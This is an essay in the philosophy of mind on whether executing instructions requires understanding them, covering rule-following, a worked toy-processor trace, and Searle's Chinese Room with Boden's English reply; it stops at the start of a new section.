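# Must a system understand its instructions in order to execute them?

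## The question and the terms it depends on

Whether a system must understand an instruction to execute it is a question in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of language. An *instruction* is a sign or state that specifies something to do, such as a sentence in a recipe, a line of a program, or a pattern of charges in a memory chip. To *execute* an instruction is to produce what it specifies, whatever goes on inside the system. When a person executes an instruction, such as by filling in a tax form correctly, we usually assume without noticing that they understood it. Computers also execute instructions, but few people think that a pocket calculator understands arithmetic.

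A clerk, a pocket calculator and a woman who reads Georgian but no English all respond to the request "add 68 and 57" with 125. The clerk reads the request and works out the sum on paper. The calculator receives it as a series of key presses and displays the result. The woman recognises the numerals, which are the same in both languages, but can't read the word "add", so she guesses that somebody wants a total and writes it down.

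All three answers are correct, and that alone tells us little about the part that the request played in producing them.

### Conforming to a rule, being guided by it, following it

Most of the relevant philosophy is about rules rather than instructions, but the two are closely related. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work started the modern discussion, treated requests and orders as rules, according to *Rule-Following*, PhilPapers' short guide to the literature. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, likewise accepts instructions of the form "if C, do A" as one kind of rule, alongside permissions such as the chess rule that a player may castle.

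A system *conforms to* a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, whether or not the rule plays any part in causing that behaviour. For example, Johannes Kepler's laws include the rule that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times (NASA, *Orbits and Kepler's Laws*). Mars conforms to this rule, although it contains no statement of it and would move the same way if Kepler had never written it down. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, called this relation "fitting". A rule fits behaviour when it describes the behaviour truly, and in that sense falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies.

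A stone that drops off a cliff falls ½*gt*² in time *t*, and Searle (1997) points out in *The Explanation of Cognition* that one could describe the stone as a device that computes this function. The usual answer, which he reports, is that a computation may describe a system that doesn't carry it out, as with the stone, which has no representations for a computation to work on.

Boghossian argues that conforming to a rule is neither enough for following it nor necessary. It is not enough because any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules at once. For example, a circuit can compare two binary numbers column by column and write a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1, an operation logicians call "exclusive or". Given 68 (1000100) and 57 (0111001), which have no 1s in the same column, the circuit outputs 1111101, which is 125. This is the correct sum, so the circuit conforms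 to the rule for addition in this case, but given 1 and 1 it outputs 0 instead of 2.

A person can also follow a rule without conforming to it. A clerk who forgets to carry and writes 115 has failed to conform to the rule for addition, yet he was following it, and that is why he will accept the correction. Boghossian warns that even if we can judge behaviour by a rule, it doesn't follow that anyone was following the rule. His example is a roulette player who bets everything on 36 because of a hunch. We can criticise her by the rules of evidence, although she was following no rule at all. The warning matters a good deal for machines, because a teacher can mark a calculator's answers right or wrong, but the marks don't show what went on in the calculator.

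A rule *guides* a system when a representation of the rule causes the system to behave as the rule specifies. Quine imagined a Danish town where one school teaches English from an old grammar modelled on Latin and another from a streamlined modern one. He supposed that both grammars generate exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits every boy's speech but guides only the half of the boys who were taught it, because it caused only those boys to speak as they do.

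Quine's standard for guidance was stricter than the definition just given. He required the speaker to know the rule and be able to state it, which no pocket calculator can do, and he was suspicious of any intermediate kind of guidance. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers are guided by grammatical rules they can't put into words. Quine asked what evidence could show that one such set of rules was at work in a speaker's head rather than another with the same output. According to King in *Quine and Chomsky*, most philosophers believe that Chomsky answered Quine, but King does not. The problem is milder for calculators, because an engineer can open the case and trace what produced the display.

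Boghossian holds that a calculator has "internalized" the rule for addition through its programming, and that this explains its answers. This fits a device that stores a program and reads from it. But a cheap calculator may have only an adding circuit, and it isn't obvious that such a circuit represents the rule for addition. One could equally say that someone built it to conform to the rule. At most, then, a calculator is "guided" by the rule, and some calculators may not be.

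To *follow* a rule is to act on a rule that one grasps, so that one can be right or wrong by one's own standard. Boghossian's example is a person whose rule is to answer every email on receipt. Suppose that a scientist who likes this rule secretly rewires her brain, so that she answers emails at once like a zombie. The rule now figures among the causes of her behaviour, since the scientist acted on it, and still she isn't following it. For that, the rule has to be her reason. He sets out four conditions:

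- The person has accepted the rule in some way.
- She acts correctly, relative to what she has accepted, if the rule's condition holds and she does what it prescribes.
- Her acceptance of the rule explains what she does.
- Her acceptance also *rationalises* what she does, which means that it makes sense of the action as something done for a reason.

The reason doesn't have to be a good one. A gambler who bets on black after a run of reds is following a bad rule, and the rule makes sense of his bet without justifying it. In Boghossian's view, the calculator meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because it doesn't act for reasons.

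Searle requires more of a rule-follower, who must, among other things, be able to become conscious of the rule, have the concepts in which it is framed, and be free to break it. These conditions accurately describe a driver in England keeping to the left. It is less clear that each one is necessary, and anyone who adopts them all has assumed from the start that present-day calculators don't follow rules.

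So the clerk follows the request, and the calculator is at best guided by it. The Georgian reader knows how to add, and she followed the rule for addition as fully as the clerk did. But she merely conformed to the instruction to add, because she couldn't read the English sentence and so it wasn't her reason for adding.

### Three things that one may understand

Her case also shows that "did she understand the request?" combines several questions. A person may understand which act a request calls for, what its signs refer to, or what the task is for. The Georgian reader knew what "68" and "57" refer to but had to guess the act. The clerk knew both. He may not have known what the total was for, or even whether he was adding up invoices or schoolchildren, but nobody would say for that reason that he had failed to understand "add 68 and 57".

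The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that in 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a program in plain English that a person carries out by hand. The operator looks things up, applies the steps and writes down strings such as "N–QB7". He knows which act each instruction calls for, but he need not know how to play chess, what "N–QB7" refers to, or even that the program's purpose is to play chess.

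Even which act is meant depends on how the act is described. The operator understands that he is to write down a certain string but not that he is to move a knight, though his opponent would say he has just moved one. Anyone who claims that execution requires understanding therefore has to specify which instruction they mean. The defensible version of the claim concerns the act as the instruction describes it. If the claim also required knowing the instruction's purpose, it would be false, since people carry out orders every day without knowing what they are for.

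### Syntax, semantics and semantic access

*Syntax* concerns the shapes of signs and how they combine, while *semantics* concerns what the signs mean or refer to. The two can be clearly separated in a computer, and the philosopher Vincent Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, separates them by distinguishing levels of description. On the physical level, the states of some switches cause changes in others. On the syntactical level, those states count as instances of types, such as 0 and 1, and the machine turns some strings of them into others according to an algorithm. On the symbolic level, the strings stand for something, such as numbers, letters or words.

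The same process on the syntactical level can serve several functions on the symbolic level. Müller's example is the exclusive-or circuit, which one observer may describe as performing a logical operation and another as adding. Nothing in the switches favours either description. Müller remarks that when his calculator shows "844$", this means something to him but not to the calculator.

A system has *semantic access* if the meaning of its signs can affect what it does, beyond the effect of their shape or physical form. Suppose the 68 is an amount in pounds and the 57 an amount in dollars. A clerk who knows this may stop and ask what the total is supposed to represent, while the calculator displays 125 whatever the units are.

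That is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test. If one number has a pound sign beside it and the other has a dollar sign, any programmer can write software that halts because the signs have different shapes. Wherever a difference in meaning comes with a difference in shape, a system that responds only to shape can behave as though it responded to meaning. Saying that a system has semantic access is a claim about what causes its behaviour, and no single output can establish that.

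Searle builds semantic access into his account of rules. When he drives on the left in England, he holds, the semantic content of the rule is part of what causes him to drive as he does. British cars being what they are, the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest to the centre line" would produce the same driving, but it isn't the rule he follows. (His own term for such behaviour is "rule guided", which makes his guidance much more demanding than the calculator's.)

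Other philosophers doubt that meaning drives mental processes, even in people. Jerry Fodor, whom Müller quotes, held that mental processes are sensitive to the syntax, or form, of mental representations and not to their meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists this as the causal-syntactic theory of mental processes. Fodor still held that thoughts have meanings, so on his view a system could have meaningful states and lack semantic access to them.

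### The argument and the ways to answer it

With these terms in place, the inference from execution to understanding looks like this:

1. To execute an instruction is to do what it specifies because it specifies it.
2. Doing that requires grasping what the instruction specifies.
3. This system executes instructions.
4. So this system understands its instructions.

Step 2 supplies the *comprehension premise*, the claim that executing an instruction requires understanding what it specifies. Step 1 reasonably narrows the neutral sense of "execute". Without the word "because", the Georgian reader's lucky guess would count as execution, even though a lucky guess doesn't show that she understood English.

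The computer looks like a counterexample. It executes instructions, which seems to make step 3 true of it, but people generally agree that it does not understand what those instructions specify, which makes step 4 false. If both judgements are right, step 1 or step 2 must be false.

The argument depends heavily on what "because" means. If it reports only a cause, step 3 is true of the calculator, since the key presses did cause it to display 125. But step 2 then loses its support, since a sign can cause things through its shape alone. If "because" gives a reason, step 2 is close to a truism, as nobody can act on a reason they haven't grasped. But step 3 is then doubtful for any calculator, since calculators don't act for reasons if Boghossian is right. The argument appears to prove that calculators understand only if one reads "because" causally in step 3 and as giving a reason in step 2.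 To rescue it, one would need a single sense of "because" in which all three premises are true of the machine.

The main responses are these:

- Computers do not execute instructions in the sense of step 1; Müller takes this line, and compares a computer running a program to a vending machine that takes coins and releases a can.
- The comprehension premise is false, because a system can do what an instruction specifies, and do it on account of the instruction, when only the instruction's shape affects it.
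- Computers do understand a little, as the philosopher John Haugeland suggested when he wrote, in a passage that Müller quotes, that we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only by taking it to respond to the program as meaningful.
- The comprehension premise holds for some kinds of instruction, perhaps requests in ordinary language, and fails for others, such as machine code.
- People are no better placed than computers, either because human thought also runs on form alone or because nothing about a person settles what she means by her words.

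Müller and someone who flatly denies the comprehension premise can agree about everything that happens inside the machine. They disagree about how much the word "execute" should cover, and an engineer could reasonably tell them to settle that by picking a convention. Haugeland's disagreement with Müller is more substantive. Müller thinks that calling a computer's states "symbols" is irrelevant to how it functions, whereas Haugeland thinks a processor that didn't respond to meaning would not be executing a program at all.

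The reply about people challenges the contrast that made the computer look like a special case, and leaves the four steps alone. Its best-known source, and the source of the sum, is a 1982 book on Wittgenstein by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes how Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what fact about a person makes 125 the right answer to "68 + 57", given everything she has so far meant by "plus". If there is no such fact, the clerk's advantage over the calculator needs another explanation.

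The dispute is about as old as the theory of computing. In 1936 Turing defined his abstract computing machine by analysing what a human clerk does with pencil and paper. Wittgenstein, whose best-known remarks on rules appeared posthumously in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what separates following a rule from merely acting in accordance with one. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) described a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following an English rulebook. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, replied in 1988 that the man must at least understand the rulebook. This *English reply* moved attention from the Chinese symbols to the instructions for handling them. Language models have since added the case of a system that takes requests in ordinary English while the hardware underneath executes code.

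## What a processor does when it executes an instruction

A processor is the part of a computer that executes instructions. Commercial processors have hundreds of operations, but a much smaller imaginary machine shows the principle. This one has sixteen memory cells, numbered 0 to 15, each holding eight bits. A bit is anything that can be in either of two states, which engineers write as 0 and 1. In an electronic machine, the states are voltages. *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* (Bozşahin, 2018) describes the link between voltages and digits as a mapping, in which a low voltage might count as 0.

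The processor also has three small stores of its own, called registers. The *program counter* holds the number of the memory cell that holds the next instruction. The *instruction register* holds the instruction the processor is executing, and the *accumulator* holds the number it is working on.

Every instruction is eight bits long. The first four bits select an operation and the last four select a memory cell. The program for adding 68 and 57, with its data, looks like this:

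| Cell | Contents | What the programmer means by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 0100 | Load the contents of cell 4 into the accumulator |
| 1 | 0010 0101 | Add the contents of cell 5 to the accumulator |
| 2 | 0011 0110 | Store the contents of the accumulator in cell 6 |
| 3 | 1111 0000 | Halt |
| 4 | 0100 0100 | 68 |
| 5 | 0011 1001 | 57 |
| 6 | 0000 0000 | Space for the total |

### From 68 and 57 to 125

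A clock sends regular pulses that drive the processor through three steps, over and over. In the *fetch* step, the processor copies the contents of the memory cell whose address is in the program counter into the instruction register, and the counter goes up by one. In the *decode* step, the bits in the instruction register switch some circuits on and others off. In the *execute* step, the data pass through the circuits that are on.

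| Step | Program counter | Instruction register | Accumulator | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 0000 0000 | 0000 0000 | |
| Fetch | 0001 | 0001 0100 | 0000 0000 | Cell 0 goes to the instruction register |
| Decode | 0001 | 0001 0100 | 0000 0000 | 0001 connects memory to the accumulator; 0100 selects cell 4 |
| Execute | 0001 | 0001 0100 | 0100 0100 | The accumulator now holds 68 |
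| Fetch | 0010 | 0010 0101 | 0100 0100 | Cell 1 goes to the instruction register |
| Decode | 0010 | 0010 0101 | 0100 0100 | 0010 switches on the adder; 0101 selects cell 5 |
| Execute | 0010 | 0010 0101 | 0111 1101 | The accumulator now holds 125 |
| Fetch | 0011 | 0011 0110 | 0111 1101 | Cell 2 goes to the instruction register |
| Decode | 0011 | 0011 0110 | 0111 1101 | 0011 connects the accumulator to memory; 0110 selects cell 6 |
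| Execute | 0011 | 0011 0110 | 0111 1101 | Cell 6 now holds 125 |
| Fetch | 0100 | 1111 0000 | 0111 1101 | Cell 3 goes to the instruction register |
| Decode | 0100 | 1111 0000 | 0111 1101 | 1111 connects to the switch that stops the clock |
| Execute | 0100 | 1111 0000 | 0111 1101 | The clock stops |

The adder has one small circuit for each column of bits. Each circuit takes in the two bits of its column and any carry from the column to its right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these inputs are 1, and it sends a carry to the left if at least two of them are. As it happens, 68 and 57 produce no carries. (Eight bits can't hold a total above 255, and this limit will matter for the question of which function a machine computes.)

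A processor decodes an instruction using gates, which are circuits whose output depends on the voltages coming in. It has no list of meanings in which to look up the bits. Four wires run from the instruction register to the gates. One gate gives a high voltage only when the wires carry 0, 0, 1 and 0, and its output switches on the adder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nothing inside a computer literally reads the data. The man in Searle's room at least recognises the form of his strings of symbols, whereas a processor only has transistors that change state.

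The effect of a pattern of bits therefore depends on the wiring around it. Suppose a second processor is identical except that its engineer ran the wire from the 0010 gate to a circuit for subtraction. On this processor, the same program leaves 11 in cell 6, and neither processor has made an error. For the same reason, a program in the machine code of one family of processors usually won't run on another.

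Even within one processor, the same bits can serve as a number or an instruction. Cell 5 holds 0011 1001, which the adder takes in as 57. Suppose somebody overwrites the halt instruction with 0000 0000, a pattern that switches nothing on. The program counter then advances into the data. The contents of cell 4 do nothing, because no gate responds to 0100, but the contents of cell 5 enter the instruction register and make the processor copy the accumulator into cell 9. Nothing in the bits themselves marks them as a number or an instruction.

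### Compilers and interpreters

Programmers rarely write in bits. A line in a high-level language, which is designed for people to read, might be "total = price + postage". A *compiler* is a program that translates such a line into another language, usually the machine code of a particular processor. A very simple compiler would split the line into names and signs, give each name a memory cell, and match the line to the pattern "name = name + name". It would then fill in the cell numbers in its template for that pattern, which consists of a load, an add and a store. The result is the contents of cells 0, 1 and 2 above.

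The English words disappear during compilation. If the programmer had written "weight" instead of "price" and "packaging" instead of "postage", the compiler would have produced the same bits. Bozşahin notes that only execution remains when a compiled program runs, so the processor does no translating.

An *interpreter*, by contrast, is a program that keeps the line in memory as data, inspects it while running, and switches to one of its own routines when it reaches the plus sign. The processor goes through its cycle for each of the interpreter's instructions, perhaps dozens of them for this one line. People can also stack such layers. In *What is a Computer?* (2018), the computer scientist William Rapaport recalls that his students programmed an imaginary processor called P88, which was simulated on a second simulated machine, which ran on an ordinary Macintosh. However many layers there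 are, a physical machine executes the instructions at the lowest one.

The compiler that translates the line is itself a program, which a processor runs by fetching, decoding and executing instructions. If those steps need no understanding, neither does translating the line correctly. Many compilers will also reject a line that adds a price to a customer's name, but they do so by comparing labels such as "number" and "text", which the programmer supplied or the compiler derived from the form of the code.

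*Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (Rapaport, 2019) gives the example of Karel, a simulated robot used to teach programming. Karel has a built-in instruction for turning left but none for turning right. A programmer can define a new instruction, "turnright", as three left turns, which leave Karel facing the same way as a right turn would. Giving a routine an English name doesn't give it the meaning of the English words, a point Rapaport credits to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. If the programmer defined "turnright" as a single left turn by mistake, Karel would turn left and the program would not flag the error.

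Rapaport allows that "turnright" has an *internal* meaning, which is its connection with the three left turns. Its *external* meaning would be what it refers to outside the program, but a program can run on internal meaning alone.

### A stored program and a wired circuit

A simpler device than the toy machine has two rows of switches wired directly to an adder, which is wired to a row of lamps. When the switches are set to 68 and 57, the lamps show 125. This device has no program, so nothing in it represents an instruction to add. It only conforms to the rule for addition, within its range.

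The toy machine's program *guides* the processor in the sense defined earlier, so the processor does more than conform. The pattern in cell 1 represents an operation and causes the machine to perform it. If one bit there changes, so that 0010 becomes 0011, the machine stores 68 in cell 5 instead of adding, then stores 68 in cell 6 and halts.

This dependence also helps answer the objection that anything can count as running a program. Searle argued that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of Wordstar, an early word processor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including David Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a matching pattern isn't enough, because a computer *would* also have gone through different states if its program or input had been different. The toy machine passes this test, as the changed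 bit shows, but the wall fails it because nobody can edit its supposed copy of Wordstar.

But the program guides the processor only down to a certain level. It specifies that the processor should add, but not how. The rule about carrying isn't in memory, so the adder merely conforms to it, as in the device with the lamps. Adding is a *primitive operation* of this machine, a step that it performs without consulting a further instruction. The cycle of fetching and executing isn't in memory either. Rapaport makes the same point about Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine by working from a coded description of it. The universal machine has one program of its own, the fetch-execute cycle, and he says that it doesn't follow this program but is "hardwired" to behave that way. When it scans a code for "print 1", it prints a 1 without first thinking about what the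 code means.

Müller accurately describes programming as setting switches that happen to be in the same memory as the data, but these switches have a structure. The pattern 0101 selects cell 5 whether the processor is loading, adding or storing, and 0010 switches on the adder whichever cell the other bits select. Someone who knows the code can therefore predict what a new combination will do. This seems to be enough for the contents of cell 1 to count as a representation for guidance in the weak sense.

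### Competence without comprehension

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett said such machines have "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) starts with an angry critic of Darwin, Robert MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin showed, and that Turing similarly showed that a perfect calculating machine need not know what arithmetic is. Before Turing, "computers" were people who calculated for a living. They knew what arithmetic was, and many had degrees in mathematics, but Turing realized that they didn't need this knowledge to do the calculations.

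The argument rests on Turing's analysis of the work of human computers, which Dennett describes in a later essay, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*. Turing divided each of their tasks into simpler steps, until no step took any judgement and a machine could do the job. For example, a person may have trouble telling a long row of nines from a row that is one digit shorter. Turing replaced that one act of recognition with a series of easier ones, each involving only a few symbols.

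The engineers who built the first stored-program computers had to take the same approach. In his 1945 report on one of them, the EDVAC, John von Neumann wrote that the instructions must be given in "absolutely exhaustive detail" and that the device would then carry them out without further intelligent help from people (quoted in Rapaport's survey).

The trace above supports Dennett. No step in it depends on knowing what a number is or what the total is for. Given the correct voltages for two bits and a possible carry, each column of the adder produces the correct output voltage.

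The comprehension premise is about whatever executes the instruction. Someone who understood addition designed the adder, and someone who wanted a total wrote the program, but neither of them executes the instruction, and the engineer who designed the adder may have died years before the program runs. In the later essay, Dennett raises the objection that the understanding is still there, in people like these. He answers that, as Turing realised, computers could come to redesign themselves and leave their original designer far behind, but that answer isn't needed here.

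The philosopher Fred Dretske took the reply further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add; we add by using them. On that view, the toy machine lacks even the competence. This is plausible for a pocket calculator in somebody's hand, but less so for a payroll program that runs overnight while the staff are asleep. Dretske could still say that the staff are using the program to do their adding.

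Dennett says a processor "sorta" understands the command to add two numbers, because it reliably adds them and puts the sum in the right place. He sees no sharp line between this and real understanding. He writes that as competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that there is no comprehension.

For the toy machine, though, saying that it "sorta understands" adds nothing to the trace. Dennett talks this way because it helps us keep track of levels. A chess programmer can rely on the processor to add without thinking about gates. That is a good reason for engineers to use the phrase, but it doesn't support the comprehension premise. If a processor's understanding is just reliable adding, then "executing an add instruction requires understanding it" means only that executing it requires reliably adding.

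### Haugeland and Müller

John Haugeland wanted to say something stronger. He argued in 2002 that a processor must, in a sense, understand the commands in its programs, since it executes them in accordance with their specifications and we can't otherwise make sense of its doing so. His claim was narrower than it sounds. It applies to operation codes such as 0010. Data such as the 68 can mean something too, in his view, but only within a wider system that includes devices for detecting things in the outside world. He also thought that genuine intelligence requires a capacity for commitment in how one lives, so he was not crediting processors with minds. (Boden's claim that programs have a minimal semantics is similar.)

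The trace gives Haugeland some support. We could describe the whole run in terms of voltages and use that description to predict which lamps would light. But we couldn't tell from it that the machine had executed a program, or that it had done so correctly. If a worn-out gate changed the total to 124, the voltages would still obey the laws of physics, and we would have to say what 0010 was supposed to do before we could call 124 a mistake.

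Müller thinks such talk describes the machine but plays no part in how it works. Given a certain state and input, the machine goes through a series of physical changes and ends in another state. He also worries that if every processor needs meaningful primitives, as Haugeland claims, then every computer has meanings built in from the start, and someone has to explain where they came from.

Müller's account seems right about causes. The machine still produces 125 if we cross out the right-hand column of the program table, which gives the programmer's meanings, but it produces 11 if we keep that column and rewire the gate. Haugeland also argues from what we must do to make sense of a processor to what the processor itself does. This inference requires the further premise that whatever we must assume to make sense of a thing is true of it.

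The vending machine makes this harder for Haugeland. When a customer presses B to select a row and 4 to select a place in it, the machine responds to each part separately, much as the processor responds to 0010 and 0101. If the processor responds to its codes as meaningful, Haugeland needs to explain why the vending machine doesn't. He did hold that real symbols require definite processes for writing and reading them, which might separate a processor with a memory from a vending machine without one. But a filing cabinet also lets people store and retrieve papers. Storage may well be necessary for having a program without being a sign of understanding.

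Rapaport's notion of internal meaning partly satisfies both sides. He had defended it in earlier work, and he uses it to answer a dilemma Ray Turner raised in writing about the philosophy of computer science. If the most basic instructions have no meaning, Turner argued, then the programs made from them have none either, which is absurd. But if they do have meaning, it is hard to see how a person could begin to carry them out without grasping it. Rapaport answers that the only meaning they need is internal. In the toy machine, the internal meaning of 0010 is that it switches on the adder.

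Haugeland can then say that 0010 means something within the machine, and that the machine's response depends on it. Müller's worry about built-in meanings loses its force, since 0010 got this meaning when an engineer connected a wire. But internal meaning can't support the comprehension premise. A clerk's understanding of the word "add" is separate from his act of writing down a total, so it can help explain that act. The internal meaning of 0010, however, is the connection that produces the response. Saying that the processor must understand 0010 before executing it would, in this sense, mean only that the gate must be connected to the adder.

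## The man in Searle's room and the rulebook he can read

In 1980 Searle imagined a person taking the processor's place and reading the program, which nobody does inside the toy machine, and asked what that person would understand. The writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a story with a similar idea in 1961. Searle was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

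His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people, if asked, would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give answers like this because it contained general information about restaurants.

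In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines that he is in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and he isn't even sure that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. The people outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, which they call by names he never hears:

- The "script" comes without any rules.
- The "story" comes with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the script.
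- The "questions" come with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.

The people outside call the symbols the man hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes.

Searle adds a control case in which the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that to outsiders his Chinese answers also pass for a native speaker's. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones, so his failure with the Chinese stories isn't a general inability to understand stories.

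Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he has everything the program could give a computer and still understands nothing of the Chinese stories. He also thinks nobody has given any reason to suppose such a program is even part of what happens when he understands English.

### Who executes which instruction

Suppose one of the slips contains a request, in Chinese, for the sum of 68 and 57. The man understands his English rules for handling the shapes, and he executes them one by one until he hands out the characters for 125. The slip is also an instruction, and the room produces the sum it calls for, but the man doesn't know that the slip is a request.

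The best-known objection to Searle, the *systems reply*, is about the Chinese slip. Its proponents concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that does understand the request. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stocks of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil called him a mere implementer, of no significance.

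Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The man could then work outdoors, since the whole system is inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply say that he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the Chinese subsystem would just be a part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to English rules.

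Others doubt that the man and the system become the same thing. The philosopher David Cole imagines slips with questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe the man's own height or breakfast. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man running the program.

Whoever is right about the Chinese slip, the man who memorises the rulebook still has to understand its English rules, though he now recalls them instead of reading them. Searle accepts this. In a later version of the story, where the room is inside a robot's head, he writes that he doesn't "understand anything except the rules for symbol manipulation", and the English reply is about that exception.

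### The English reply

Boden (1990), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, argues that running a program involves some understanding, at least of the rulebook, whether a man or a machine runs it. One can set out her argument in four steps:

1. The man in the room does the work that a processor does in a computer.
2. He can do this work only because he understands the rulebook.
3. So a processor that does the same work must also understand its instructions, at least a little.
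4. So running a program always involves some understanding.

Step 1 comes from Searle, who says that as far as the Chinese is concerned he simply behaves like a computer. Boden defends step 2 in a passage reprinted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*. She says the man could forget 99 per cent of his English vocabulary, including words such as "restaurant" and "chlorophyll", and it would make no difference to his work. He may need "find", "compare", "two", "triangular" and "window", though his grasp of them could be much thinner than Searle's. He has to understand conditional sentences if any rule tells him to give out a squiggle when he sees a squoggle. He probably also needs some way of expressing negation, order in time and generality.

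The part of English that remains, Boden says, is equivalent to the programming language that a computer would understand if it gave the same answers. Boden's man knows only how to compare shapes, select some of them and do one thing or another depending on the result, which is not so far from what a processor's instructions specify. Comparing him to a machine is therefore less odd than comparing an educated adult's command of English to a processor's response to its code.

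But she describes the programming language as one that a computer "understood", which assumes that computers understand their programming languages. The argument was supposed to settle whether they do.

### From the man to the processor

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. A hotel doorman can do his job only because he understands the instruction to open the door when a guest arrives. If the hotel replaces him with a photoelectric cell and a motor, they do the same work, but nobody would conclude that they understand the instruction. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle says that such doors "understand" instructions only metaphorically. In his view, we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our own purposes.

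The processor in the toy machine resembles the automatic door in this respect. The pattern 0010 raises the voltage on a wire, and the adder comes on. The man, however, responds to an English rule according to what its words mean. If he also reads French, somebody could replace his rulebook with a French translation and he would hand out the same symbols, even though the sentences have different shapes. An engineer could make a processor run another processor family's machine code by adding a second decoder, but that decoder would also be a set of wires responding to shapes.

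Searle can consistently object to Boden's inference from the man to the computer, even though he makes one himself, because his starts from something the man lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". If that is true, and the man can run the program without coming to understand Chinese, then a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running it. Boden argues from something the man has, but a man brings a great deal into the room that no processor has, and his English may be part of it.

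Boden points out that the man in the room is a conscious agent, while a computer's central processing unit is not. She also argues, against Searle's treatment of the robot, that people, not brains, understand English. In her view, the brain makes understanding possible, and it is a category mistake to say that the brain itself understands. But if a brain is the wrong kind of thing to understand English, it is hard to see why a processor should be the right kind of thing to understand machine code. She could answer, as her wording suggests, that the computer as a whole understands its programming language. In that case, the man in the room is a poor stand-in for whatever does the understanding.

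Step 2 is also open to doubt, because the man might have learned the job without a rulebook. Suppose his trainers show him two rows of Chinese numerals, whose meaning he doesn't know. They drill him to work from right to left, one pair of signs at a time. He responds to each pair by laying down another sign and, in some cases, a counter for the next column. With ten possible numerals in each row, and a counter either present or absent, he has 200 responses to learn. Given the rows for 068 and 057, he responds to 8 and 7 with the sign for 5 and a counter. He responds to 6, 5 and the counter with the sign for 2 and another counter, and to 0, 0 and that counter with the sign for 1, which makes 125. Nobody gave him an instruction to add, so he has added the numbers without understanding one.

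Boden could object that this man resembles the device with switches and lamps, which has no program. But the trainers can extend the drill to a page of code. When he sees 0010, he starts his adding routine, and when he sees 0101, he takes the numerals from slot 5 in a rack. If somebody changes the signs on the page, he does something else. He now executes a stored program, but he learns nothing from the page, which only sets off one trained response after another.

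Nobody could realistically drill a man to hold a conversation in Chinese this way, because human memory and patience are too limited. But those limits don't show that the job requires him to understand his instructions.

Boden claims that we can tell from the behaviour of the man in Searle's room that he understands some English. The drilled man also casts doubt on this claim, because he looks at the page and reaches for the right symbols much as the reader does. To tell them apart, we would have to do something the job doesn't require, such as asking them in different words what the page says.

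Boden could answer that the drilled man does understand his code, though only slightly. She holds that learning a language consists in setting up the right causal connections, including connections between words and the procedures they start, and drill sets up such connections. Whether this answer would save step 2 depends on whether such connections amount to understanding.

### Chrisley's weaker claim

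In *Weak Strong AI*, Ron Chrisley develops the English reply into a more cautious thesis. He accepts Boden's point that the man in the room must understand enough to recognise the symbols and read the rulebook. He then defends "Weak Strong AI", the claim that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding solely by running a program. The claim leaves open whether understanding Chinese is one of them. Chrisley contends that Searle's room can't be used as an argument against Weak Strong AI.

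He seems to be right about that. Searle's method is to run the program yourself and see whether you come to understand anything new. This works for Chinese, which the man didn't know when he went in, but not for the rules, because he could already read the English they are written in. Similarly, you can't find out whether a course teaches people English by enrolling only native speakers.

But for the same reason, the room doesn't support Chrisley's thesis either. The man had to understand English before he could run the program, so running it didn't give him that understanding. If we read Boden's step 4 as a claim about what running a program requires, understanding is a precondition of running it, whereas Chrisley needs understanding to be a result.

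Searle makes a related point in his conclusion. He says that he put a man into the system because a man really does understand things, which lets us see that the program adds nothing to what the man already understood. This may be too strong, since the man presumably learns something about the shapes of Chinese characters. But a defender of Weak Strong AI still has to explain how running a program could give some understanding to a machine that had none.

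### Meaning from consequences inside the machine

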